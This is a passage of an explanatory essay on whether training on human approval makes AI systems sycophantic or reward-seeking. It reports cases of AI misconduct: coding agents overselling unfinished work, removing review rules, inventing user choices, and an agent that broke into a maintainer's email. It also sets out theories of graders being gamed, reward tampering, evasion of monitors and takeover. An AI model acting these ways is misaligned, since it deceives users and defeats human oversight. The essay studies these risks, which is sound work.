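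Naveed and Fain's own study suggests how users' ratings would affect a model that resists pressure. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. On a test of factual questions in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and 198 others each used one for feedback on their emails.

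Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the uninstructed one. The study found no detectable differences between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were, but with only about 50 people per version, it could easily have missed modest ones.

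In this study, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's, adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot did not increase approval. But the most accurate version received less approval, even though it was instructed to stay respectful when it disagreed. Training on ratings like these might not make an already agreeable model much more flattering, but it would make the model less likely to stand by a correct answer when a user objects.

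## Do today's models aim at looking successful?

Training on approval can reward work that only looks good, but that does not establish what the finished models have learned. In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers. Greenblatt thinks current models show *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to make their work look successful, possibly even when this makes it less likely to succeed.

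The evidence came mostly from Greenblatt's use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on long programming and research projects with little supervision. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone but reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where a gap was hard to spot. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down what it hadn't.

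In one project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers. The script printed errors and failed, but the model reported that the job was done.

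The model ignored written instructions to be thorough, so Greenblatt made it go through a checklist and state in writing that it had completed the task before it could stop. Sometimes it wrote this without having completed the task. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model often cited time limits that did not exist, but it responded much better to a hint from a person.

The reviewers were also easy to persuade. A second copy of the model, told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, judged simple cases reasonably well. On harder projects, the first model's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer of achievements that were not real, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could accomplish less and still look better, much as polished arguments persuaded Wen and colleagues' human judges.

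These problems were worst where work was hard to check. Greenblatt attributes this mainly to poor grading of such work during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices a botched section but not a missing one, training rewards leaving out a section rather than botching it. Reviewers and instructions tailored to each problem solved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another, but a person had to judge what to look for.

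The account describes one expert's experience and gives few rates. Greenblatt deliberately gave the models work near the limit of their abilities and expects the behaviour to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Other people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability, but the models often named a flaw as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there was one. One model had built a set of multi-step questions that gave away an intermediate answer, and it showed Greenblatt samples without mentioning this until asked. The question is itself a hint, though, so the model's answer doesn't prove that it had noticed the flaw earlier.

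For tasks as hard for future models as these were for Opus 4.6, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. But Greenblatt thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Customers complain about unfinished programs, which gives companies a reason to fix the problem, but customers are less likely to complain about a research argument whose flaw they can't see.

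### Replies to Greenblatt

An AI company employee who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned" replied in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The employee accepted the examples and admitted having thought such behaviour was rarer and probably less important than it is, but found it less frightening than what many researchers had expected of models this capable. In the employee's view, current models follow *learned heuristics*, rules of thumb that did well in training on work that was easy to check. The employee argued that these models don't work out how their training operates so they can exploit it, pursue harmful goals across many situations, or plan to undermine oversight.

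Greenblatt agreed with most of this, but thought some OpenAI models had reasoned about their graders fairly consistently and with moderate skill. The two also discussed early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in rare cases took active steps to hide mistakes. The employee found this terrifying but did not think the finished model still did it.

Other users reported similar problems. One wrote that Opus 4.6 broke a program several times a week and then, without checking, dismissed the failing test as an old problem. Another, who runs a security company, found that when models had no real flaw to report, they presented harmless facts about a program as vulnerabilities. Some commenters found that Opus 4.7, released days after the post, left less work unfinished. One reader thought Greenblatt's explanation was too mild, because the examples would also fit a model trying as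 hard as it could to do whatever training would have rewarded.

### How often it happens in real use

The research group Transluce tried to count such cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). The researchers took 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public collection called SWE-chat and from their own work, and looked for two behaviours that Greenblatt's account had suggested:

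- *Overselling* means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, when the agent had an accurate picture available. Saying that tests passed when nobody ran them counts, even if the agent did not mean to mislead.
- *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a test or skipping a required review. It counts even if the agent admits it.

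A case was *severe* if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions against detailed written criteria, which the researchers revised after checking samples by hand. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each case marked severe by making the best argument that the behaviour was absent, and could overturn the verdict.

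The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. At that rate, someone who runs ten sessions a week would encounter severe overselling about once every five or six weeks.

In one session, an agent had to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The broken interview tool returned sixteen empty replies. Each time, the agent invented a choice for the user, and it saved these choices as the user's decisions. In another session, an agent needed someone's approval before it could add its code to the main version of a program. The agent removed that rule, added its code, and restored the rule. The unreviewed code then went live automatically.

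The rates depend partly on how people work. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for agents to break. Many sessions have no review to evade. The researchers did not try to measure laziness, and their judge had trouble detecting what an agent had failed to mention, which is much of what Greenblatt described. The judge also saw only the session, so it could not always tell whether a skipped test mattered.

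*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and identified failures by looking for developers who objected to what the agent did. This method finds failures that bother users, but it misses successful overselling, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain.

The Transluce sessions give some evidence about motives. Agents that evaded a check often reasoned that skipping it was "pragmatic" because the change was small. One noted that the user had explicitly asked for a full review process, then decided to make the change directly. This looks more like trying to finish quickly than trying to impress anyone, though an agent's written reasoning may not be the cause of what it did.

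### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed a general method for telling a model's motives apart, and used it in the promise-breaking experiment with snapshots of OpenAI's o3. The method changes a model's beliefs with thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. When the researchers stated preferences in GPT-5.5's instructions, it treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

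Teaching models about one party's preference at a time, the first approach, did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aimed to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumed users shared it.

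The final version puts the grader in conflict with a rival, which is the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, invented EU regulations. Two copies of the model learn opposite versions of the conflict, as in the promise-breaking experiment. For a feature f, such as a coding style, the *grader gap* is

R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

where R is the share of the model's programs that have the feature. If a model uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs when the grader wants them, and in 30% when the rival does, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the rival has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

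Most of the tests used three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. When the researchers combined results, they converted each rate R to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. In the promise-breaking test, the gap was 78 percentage points (about 4.2 in log-odds) for the late o3 snapshot and 16 points (about 0.7) for the early one.

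### How the gap grew during training

The researchers tested four snapshots of o3 from the same training run. They trained 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader grew between the first and last snapshots, whether the rival was the user, the leadership or the EU. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems and promise-breaking tasks, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and moral-dilemma tasks.

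A later snapshot might remember the documents better. The flat gaps between the other parties do not rule this out, because better memory would also magnify a preference for the grader that was there from the start. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the results.

In the honesty tests, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often by default, before it learned anything from the invented documents, as it did after learning that the grader wanted the task done. Only the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty changed much. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot more honest, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators.

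In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken promise as a failure even if the task succeeds. It then considered whether the grader would accept an admission that it could not finish. It reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail, so it made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

### Checks on the test

To check whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, training one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned that way and that this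 version had learned its role least well. Its gap did move towards the user compared with the original model's. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret, but a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence.

Another check used models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. For one of the coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. In their summary of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note that this matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

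An independent attempt to repeat the o3 result failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The gap did not grow. This was a single attempt made during a training course, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect.

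### Habits, looking successful or being rewarded

There are three ways to read all this evidence. The models may have many separate habits that paid off in training, such as ending on a confident summary. They may have a goal of seeming successful to whoever is looking. Or they may have a goal of being rewarded, and so try to work out what the grader wants. The three readings predict different reactions if a model came to believe that graders reward frank reports of failure:

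| Reading | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Many habits | Keep overselling until further training changed the habits |
| A goal of seeming successful | Keep overselling when it expected nobody to notice |
| A goal of being rewarded | Report its failures wherever it expected a grader |

Greenblatt's own view combines the first two. Greenblatt suspects that much of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, comes from a jumble of motives that did well in training rather than from a single idea of success. The models' openness when asked supports this, because a model that consistently aimed to seem successful would have little reason to admit, at the first question, that it had skipped half the work. The employee's description of learned heuristics fits the same evidence, as do the Transluce sessions in which agents skipped checks out of haste.

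However, separate habits do not explain very well why the behaviour was so flexible. When Greenblatt blocked one excuse for stopping early, the model often found another. It also avoided testing its programs end to end, where a failure was most likely to show up, and wrote narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. A general tendency to look successful could produce these behaviours, but so could a few broad habits, such as avoiding anything that might produce an error message.

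The o3 results are the best evidence for a goal of being rewarded. Double quotation marks do not make a program look more successful to a user, so the late snapshot had little reason to favour them over the style that users wanted, other than a belief that the grader preferred them. In separate tests built to reveal this motive, the o3 snapshots discussed graders in about 30% of transcripts and acted to satisfy the grader in about 40%. When one late snapshot was asked for a random odd number and stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, it answered 4.

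The o3 snapshots had no safety training, whereas Greenblatt was using finished products. The evidence from other companies' models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of its models. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, but this does not show that the model wanted reward.

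A model that wants to look successful and one that wants to be rewarded may be impossible to tell apart in training, where the grader is also the audience. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do about equally well in training. The differences would show up only when nobody is grading, or when the grader wants something that looks bad to everyone else. Even then, test results might not hold for long. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such motives can change while a model is in use, for example as copies of it read each other's notes.

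### Why training might favour a general strategy

Habits can spread even if no grader rewards them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z measures the trait in each answer, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability before rescaling. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have higher w. The earlier formula for the growth of sycophancy is the special case in which each answer either has the trait or lacks it.

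Suppose a grader checks only whether a program works and ignores the model's summary of it. The model writes confident summaries 40% of the time and cautious ones 60% of the time. It tends to be cautious when something has gone wrong, so 60% of the programs with confident summaries work, compared with 40% of those with cautious ones. If each round of training doubles the weight of working answers relative to failing ones, the average weight is 1.6 for answers with confident summaries and 1.4 for those with cautious ones. The share of confident summaries rises to 43% after one round and, if those success rates stay the same, to about 91% after 20. Although the grader never favored confidence, training has made caution rare, so the model could end up sounding sure whether or not its program works.

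Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. This supports the view that much overselling is habit. Overselling also doesn't require a grader that is easy to fool, since confidence spreads in this example even though the grader is never wrong about the program.

Varied training may push models away from tricks that work on only one kind of task and toward working out what the grader checks. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training episodes. If all of them use the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward in all 1,000. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn reward in only ten episodes, but working out what the grader checks could still earn reward in all 1,000.

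Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of argument into a mathematical framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. The framework separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on a range of models and training methods.

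An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, also takes into account how rarely an AI reasons about reward before training. In that model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant, but with enough variety it can do so even if it starts out very rare.

The argument about variety also applies to behaviors other than reward-seeking. Making work look finished earns reward on almost every task whose grader is imperfect, and so does doing the work well. Which of these behaviors spreads fastest depends on how often the model tries each one and how much reward it earns. On a hard task, an attempt to do the work well can fail, while guessing what the grader checks may still earn some reward. Accurate graders reduce the advantage of guessing but do not eliminate it, because a model that correctly works out what an accurate grader rewards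 will also do the work well.

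## Is a system that wants approval nearly aligned or far from it?

If training produced a system whose goal was a judge's approval, the system would ordinarily behave much like one that wanted to help, since people usually approve of help. It would also know a great deal about what people like. These similarities make its goal seem close to the right one compared with other mistaken goals. But a very capable system with this goal might bring about a world with a permanently delighted judge, or a forged rating that nobody can correct, and little else that people care about.

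Two similar goals can lead to very different outcomes, because a capable system exploits whatever difference there is between them. Ratings that mix people's ends with the means to them, as Marklund and colleagues describe, can have this effect. Suppose a system runs the heating in a house and receives 20 litres of fuel a day, just enough to keep the house warm for that day. People give it 1 point for each warm day. They also like to see fuel in reserve, so they add 0.01 points each evening for every litre left in the tank. A system that plans one day ahead burns the fuel, because warmth earns 1 point and 20 unburnt litres earn only 0.2. But if those litres stay in the tank, they earn another 0.2 every evening until spring. Under the same, nearly correct scoring formula, a system that plans for a 90-day winter leaves the house cold until the last four or five days, when there is too little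 time left for saved fuel to earn more than warmth.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies this worry to a whole society. It starts from the premise that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded.

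The next premise is that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, while human reasoning stays about as good as it was. Easily measured goals would therefore gain influence, and the measures would stop tracking what they stood for. For example, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors who want to do good with their money would hire advisers who convince them that they are succeeding.

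People notice some of this and repair the measures, but Christiano's last premise is that the repairs eventually become too complicated for people to design. Systems that learn by trial and error then take over that work too, and people can judge those systems only by something else that is easy to measure. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

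This argument assumes that AI systems will spread through the economy over years rather than all at once, that countries that slow down will fall behind those that don't, and that AI helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. It doesn't require any machine to want approval. The third assumption is the most doubtful. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot flattered its users and still improved their decisions, so systems trained partly on approval can help people think.

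The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that want something other than approval and use approval to get it. A system that seeks influence will do well in training, because pleasing the judge is a good way to gain influence. Many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, but only a narrow range of goals matches what its developers intended. Christiano did not know how often training would find influence-seeking systems. Training changes successful systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system was sophisticated enough to gain by pretending.

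If influence-seeking systems survived training and people gave more power to the ones that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best strategy. Catching these systems would require a judge who could out-think them. Christiano imagined them cooperating until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* later put both halves of the essay into a mathematical model of the race between AI systems and their overseers. EleutherAI's researchers knew of no earlier attempt to quantify that race. Christiano describes mechanisms that could plausibly work this way, but does not estimate how fast they would work.

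### Penalties that teach caution

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra considered what would happen if a company scaled up a familiar training method, which she called *human feedback on diverse tasks*. The method trains one large neural network on a wide range of difficult work, such as software development, novel-writing and forecasting.

A capable network trained on human ratings would probably understand that it was in training and how people rated it. The raters would sometimes prefer a misleading result to an honest one. A system that did whatever they would rate highest would then outscore one that was always honest, and training would favour it. The developers would penalise the deceptions they caught, but this would also teach the system which deceptions they could catch.

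A small example shows why penalties may not be enough. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns 0.6 on average, and cheating earns 1 if nobody notices. Reviewers catch careless cheating half the time and careful cheating 5% of the time.

| Penalty when caught | Honest work | Careless cheating | Careful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.6 | −4.5 | 0.45 |

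Even the smallest penalty makes careless cheating score worse than honest work, so the developers see much less cheating. Careful cheating still scores better than honest work until the penalty exceeds 7. If the system learns to cheat so well that reviewers catch it only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 39.

The last step in Cotra's argument is that once AI systems do most research, faster than people can follow, human ratings no longer restrain them much. A system that wants high ratings can then secure them more reliably by taking control than by continuing to please people. Taking control is also the more reliable way to achieve most other goals it might have picked up.

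Cotra assumes that the training method will keep working as models grow, until they can do advanced research by themselves. Cotra also assumes that companies will press ahead until their models are powerful enough to defeat humanity, and that they will take only basic precautions, which stop everyday misbehaviour but aren't designed to prevent a takeover. Companies could instead choose to pause or take stronger precautions, and Cotra calls takeover likely only if nobody takes specific countermeasures.

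### The camera and the box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more formal argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains it with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly measuring how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and a learning agent receives the number as its reward. The setup involves no fallible judges, so anything that still goes wrong must have another cause.

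Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so the agent can't yet tell which one is its reward. An agent that plans far ahead has good reason to find out, and it can do so by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does this, the reward matches the paper. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes.

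University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version with a human judge, in which the agent earns reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could take the photograph down. It would also never finish protecting its camera, because it could always use more energy to make interference slightly less likely, for instance by guarding against a comet. That energy would no longer be available for growing food.

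The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test when the answer is worth having.
3. It does not start out strongly favouring the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
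6. An agent much more capable than people can beat them in a contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen points out that the third assumption would fail for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer checks whether I have won". The fourth also fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test would use up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless developers deliberately prevent this.

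The designers could try to teach the agent that the paper does not count, perhaps by pressing a button whenever a reward is false. But the agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button, a slightly more complicated explanation that still fits all its experience. Adding a second AI to guard the first might not help if the guard also wants reward. The first agent could offer to secure maximum reward for both, and Cohen sees no reason for the guard to refuse.

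The six assumptions describe an agent that chooses actions by calculating which will bring the most reward over the long term. Developers do not program this calculation into language models, so a model that performs it must have learned to.

### Whether the rating becomes the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training makes reward a system's main goal by default. Under Turner's test, a system is a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner accepted that the theoretical agent AIXI would take over its reward signal, but did not think real systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

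Turner also gave a reason why a capable system might protect itself from this goal. Suppose a robot has learned to care about tidy floors and discovers the button that delivers its reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to want to press it again, and that the floors would then stay dirty, so it leaves the button alone. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons, even though they know the drugs would be intensely pleasant. Turner expected intelligent systems to want reward to some degree, but less than they want other things.

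Christiano replied in the comments that a system choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that simply tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, noted that this depends on when ratings fail to reflect how well the task was done. If that happens only when a system seizes control of its ratings, a system might well learn to care about the task and never discover the difference. But human feedback constantly contains small errors, and a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

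How often these errors occur matters a great deal. As a rough model, suppose two ways of thinking compete inside a system, one aimed at the task and one at the rating. Each round of training multiplies the weight of each by e raised to the reward it receives. The one aimed at the rating receives 0.01 more reward each round but starts with a thousandth of the other's weight. It catches up after about 690 rounds. If it received the extra reward in only one round in a hundred, it would need about 69,000.

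Byrnes answered Finnveden that a higher score does not determine which way of thinking training produces, because other features of the training method can favour one that scores slightly lower. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern also disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the goal for a broad range of learning algorithms. Cohen thinks the disagreement is partly about words, and would describe a program that "just wants to win at chess" as having an overwhelming bias towards the intended explanation of its reward. For Cohen, the important question is whether a system doing varied work in the real world would have such a bias. Cohen doubts that anything could become far better than people at earning reward without trying to earn it.

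The experiments so far do not show that either side is right in general. The grader gap grew during the training of o3, as we would expect if Christiano's reply were right, but it did not grow in the one attempt to repeat the test, on Olmo 3. Following a grader's preferred style of quotation marks is also a much milder behavior than choosing reward over the task whenever the two conflict.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a more hopeful possibility in *Alignment by Default* (2020). A model that has learned to predict a great deal of data may already contain a concept of human values, because that concept helps it predict what people do. If developers then train the model on a proxy such as human approval, the easiest way to fit the ratings may be to use that concept, since people's values explain most of their ratings. The model would then have a better goal than the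 one its training rewarded.

Wentworth's route could fail if the model also has a ready-made concept of what raters like, because that concept explains the raters' mistakes as well. Language models are trained on plenty of text about both what benefits people and what raters like. More ratings would make the problem worse, since each mistaken rating is evidence for the wrong concept. The human simulator in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's work has the same advantage over the honest translator. Wentworth's route therefore needs ratings that are accurate, or few enough that their mistakes give little evidence for the wrong concept.

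### Four goals and three situations

How far a system is from aligned depends on which kind of approval it wants. Suppose an AI system manages a charity's savings, and a trustee rates its work every quarter. One investment has lost most of its value. In the first situation, the trustee has no way to value the investment. In the second, the trustee has seen the loss but will believe a good explanation. In the third, the system could take over the account the trustee uses to send the ratings.

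| What the system wants | The judge cannot tell | The judge can be persuaded | The judge can be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high rating now | Reports the investment at its old value | Gives whichever explanation will earn the best rating this quarter | Enters its own rating if it can do so in time for this quarter, and ignores later ones |
| High ratings for ever | Hides the loss if it expects no later audit to find it | Builds up the trustee's trust over years, perhaps by admitting small losses | Takes the account once that is safer than pleasing the trustee, then defends it |
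| Considered approval | Reports the loss, because a fully informed trustee would want it to | Gives the true explanation, but may lean on an argument that would mislead the trustee even after long thought | Leaves the account alone, because the present trustee would object |
| Benefit | Reports the loss, if the charity is better off knowing | Tells the truth and accepts a lower rating, unless it thinks a lie would serve the charity better | Leaves the account alone if it values the trustee's power to correct it, and otherwise might take it |

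If the trustee could value everything and nobody could interfere with the ratings, all four systems would report the loss, so a test under those conditions could not distinguish them.

The system that wants permanently high ratings could be the best behaved of the four for years. It has the most to lose from a scandal, so it might admit losses that the system chasing this quarter's rating would hide. But it also has a strong reason to take over the account permanently, which the short-term system lacks. Its good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised.

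A system that wants considered approval gains nothing by taking over the account, because its goal is what the present trustee would think, not the number it receives. Christiano wanted the same protection for Arthur. The protection fails if the system takes "the trustee" to mean whoever holds the post later, since it could then choose a successor who approves of everything. Turner's objection about plans that fool a judge also applies to this system.

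A system that wants to benefit people may be less safe than one that wants their considered approval. If it has a slightly wrong idea of what is good for the charity, it may see the trustee's corrections as an obstacle and take the account for the charity's sake. A system that wants considered approval would let the trustee overrule it. The choice between the two goals depends partly on how confident developers are that they have taught the system the right idea of benefit.

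### A system that is easy to satisfy

Some researchers find a system that wants only an immediate high rating relatively reassuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research compared such systems with what AI safety researchers call *schemers*, which fake good behaviour in training to pursue a long-term goal that requires power over the world. He argued that *fitness-seekers*, his term for systems whose motives centre on doing well in training, are safer in three ways.

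Systems that want approval are easy to satisfy, since developers can give a high rating with almost no effort. Each system also cares only about its own ratings. If a second copy audited the charity's accounts and earned its ratings by finding errors, it would expose the first copy, whereas two schemers with the same long-term goal might protect each other. And because these systems care about the present task, they have little reason to wait for a good moment to misbehave, so developers are likely to notice something wrong before the systems are powerful enough to do great harm.

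Satisfying a system that wants approval might greatly reduce its incentive to seize control. Suppose it expects a top rating with 60% probability if it cooperates. Seizing control would guarantee the rating if it worked and lose it otherwise, so the system gains by trying once its chance of success exceeds 60%. If developers promised the top rating whenever the system appeared to cooperate, and it was 99.9% sure they would keep the promise, it would gain by trying only if its chance of success exceeded 99.9%.

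Mallen sees four ways these systems could still lead to disaster. The most immediate is poor work that looks good. A system that does well only where somebody might check will be least useful on problems that are hard to check, and Mallen counts much of AI safety research among them. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to check, because researchers can run experiments and see whether scores rise. Capabilities could then advance quickly while safety research only looked impressive. If people rather than AI systems did most of the safety work, sloppy AI might even help by slowing progress, as long as the extra time outweighed the damage sloppy AI did to society's understanding of the world.

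The goal may also change once the system is in use. In training there is always a rating to aim at, but after release there may be none, and it is unclear what a system that wants a rating will then do. It might act as if it were still in training, or it might reflect on what it wants and come to want something unexpected. Only one copy would have to develop an ambitious goal, which it could then spread to others through shared notes or code. A system whose goal concerns only the present task has little reason to resist the new one. Mallen cites the period when the chatbot Grok kept calling itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as a case of an odd trait spreading this way, though a nickname spreads much more easily than a plan.

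Another drawback of a system that is easy to satisfy is that other people can satisfy it too. Somebody who wanted to take over a company's AI could offer its copies high ratings in return for help. Mallen thinks an offer might not even be necessary, because a system might help whoever it expected to end up in power, assuming they would reward it afterwards.

Finally, a system could become so capable that taking control would be a more reliable way to get its reward than trusting people. Offering it a 99.9% chance of reward only postpones this, and the system may doubt that people will keep their promise once they have built more powerful AI. Cohen reaches the same conclusion by arguing that an agent would keep trying to make its reward more secure. Mallen's systems, however, might care only about a short stretch of work, which would leave them little time to seize control.

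That protection depends on how developers use the systems. A system asked to make one small part of a training process more efficient has a short task and few opportunities, but one asked to advance AI research in general may treat months of work as a single task. Wanting a high rating now then becomes nearly the same as wanting high ratings forever. Continued training on real use could have a similar effect if companies reward each action for its contribution to the success of the whole project.

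Satisfying the systems has its own problems. A system that is sure of its rating may stop working hard. Developers could also reward systems for admitting to bad motives and then withdraw the ones that did, but doing this repeatedly would select for systems that have the same motives and don't admit them, which is again the problem in Cotra's argument. Mallen calls the whole analysis speculative and expects that developers will eventually have to avoid producing fitness-seekers altogether.

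### The 2026 Hinton Lectures

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both described RLHF as a temporary fix. Hinton distinguished a system that produces answers people like from one that pursues the goals people intended. He compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

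Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In 2019 he had expected a slower failure, with AI spread widely through the economy, but also warned that fast progress would make the problems worse. The new forecast is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, but it carries weight because Christiano has worked on this problem for more than a decade and has often argued that parts of it could be solved.

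Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. While trying to complete a challenge, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When a maintainer of the code stood in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second identity that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

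The agent wanted the maintainer's approval only as a means of completing its task, and it set out to manufacture that approval. This is closer to the second half of *What failure looks like* than to a system that wants ratings for their own sake. The maintainer would have faced the same false user and the same stolen email with either motive.

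## Can the judge be made harder to fool?

Many of the failures described so far began with a judge who could not check what a model told them. Researchers have tried giving the judge an opponent that argues against the model, a critic that looks for flaws, information about the consequences of an answer, or a check that doesn't depend on opinion. Each of these can make a judge more accurate on the answers models give today. When developers train a model against the improved judge, however, approval will almost certainly rise but accuracy may not.

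### An opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge who knows less than either picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a system that lies will usually lose to an equally capable opponent trying to expose the lie.

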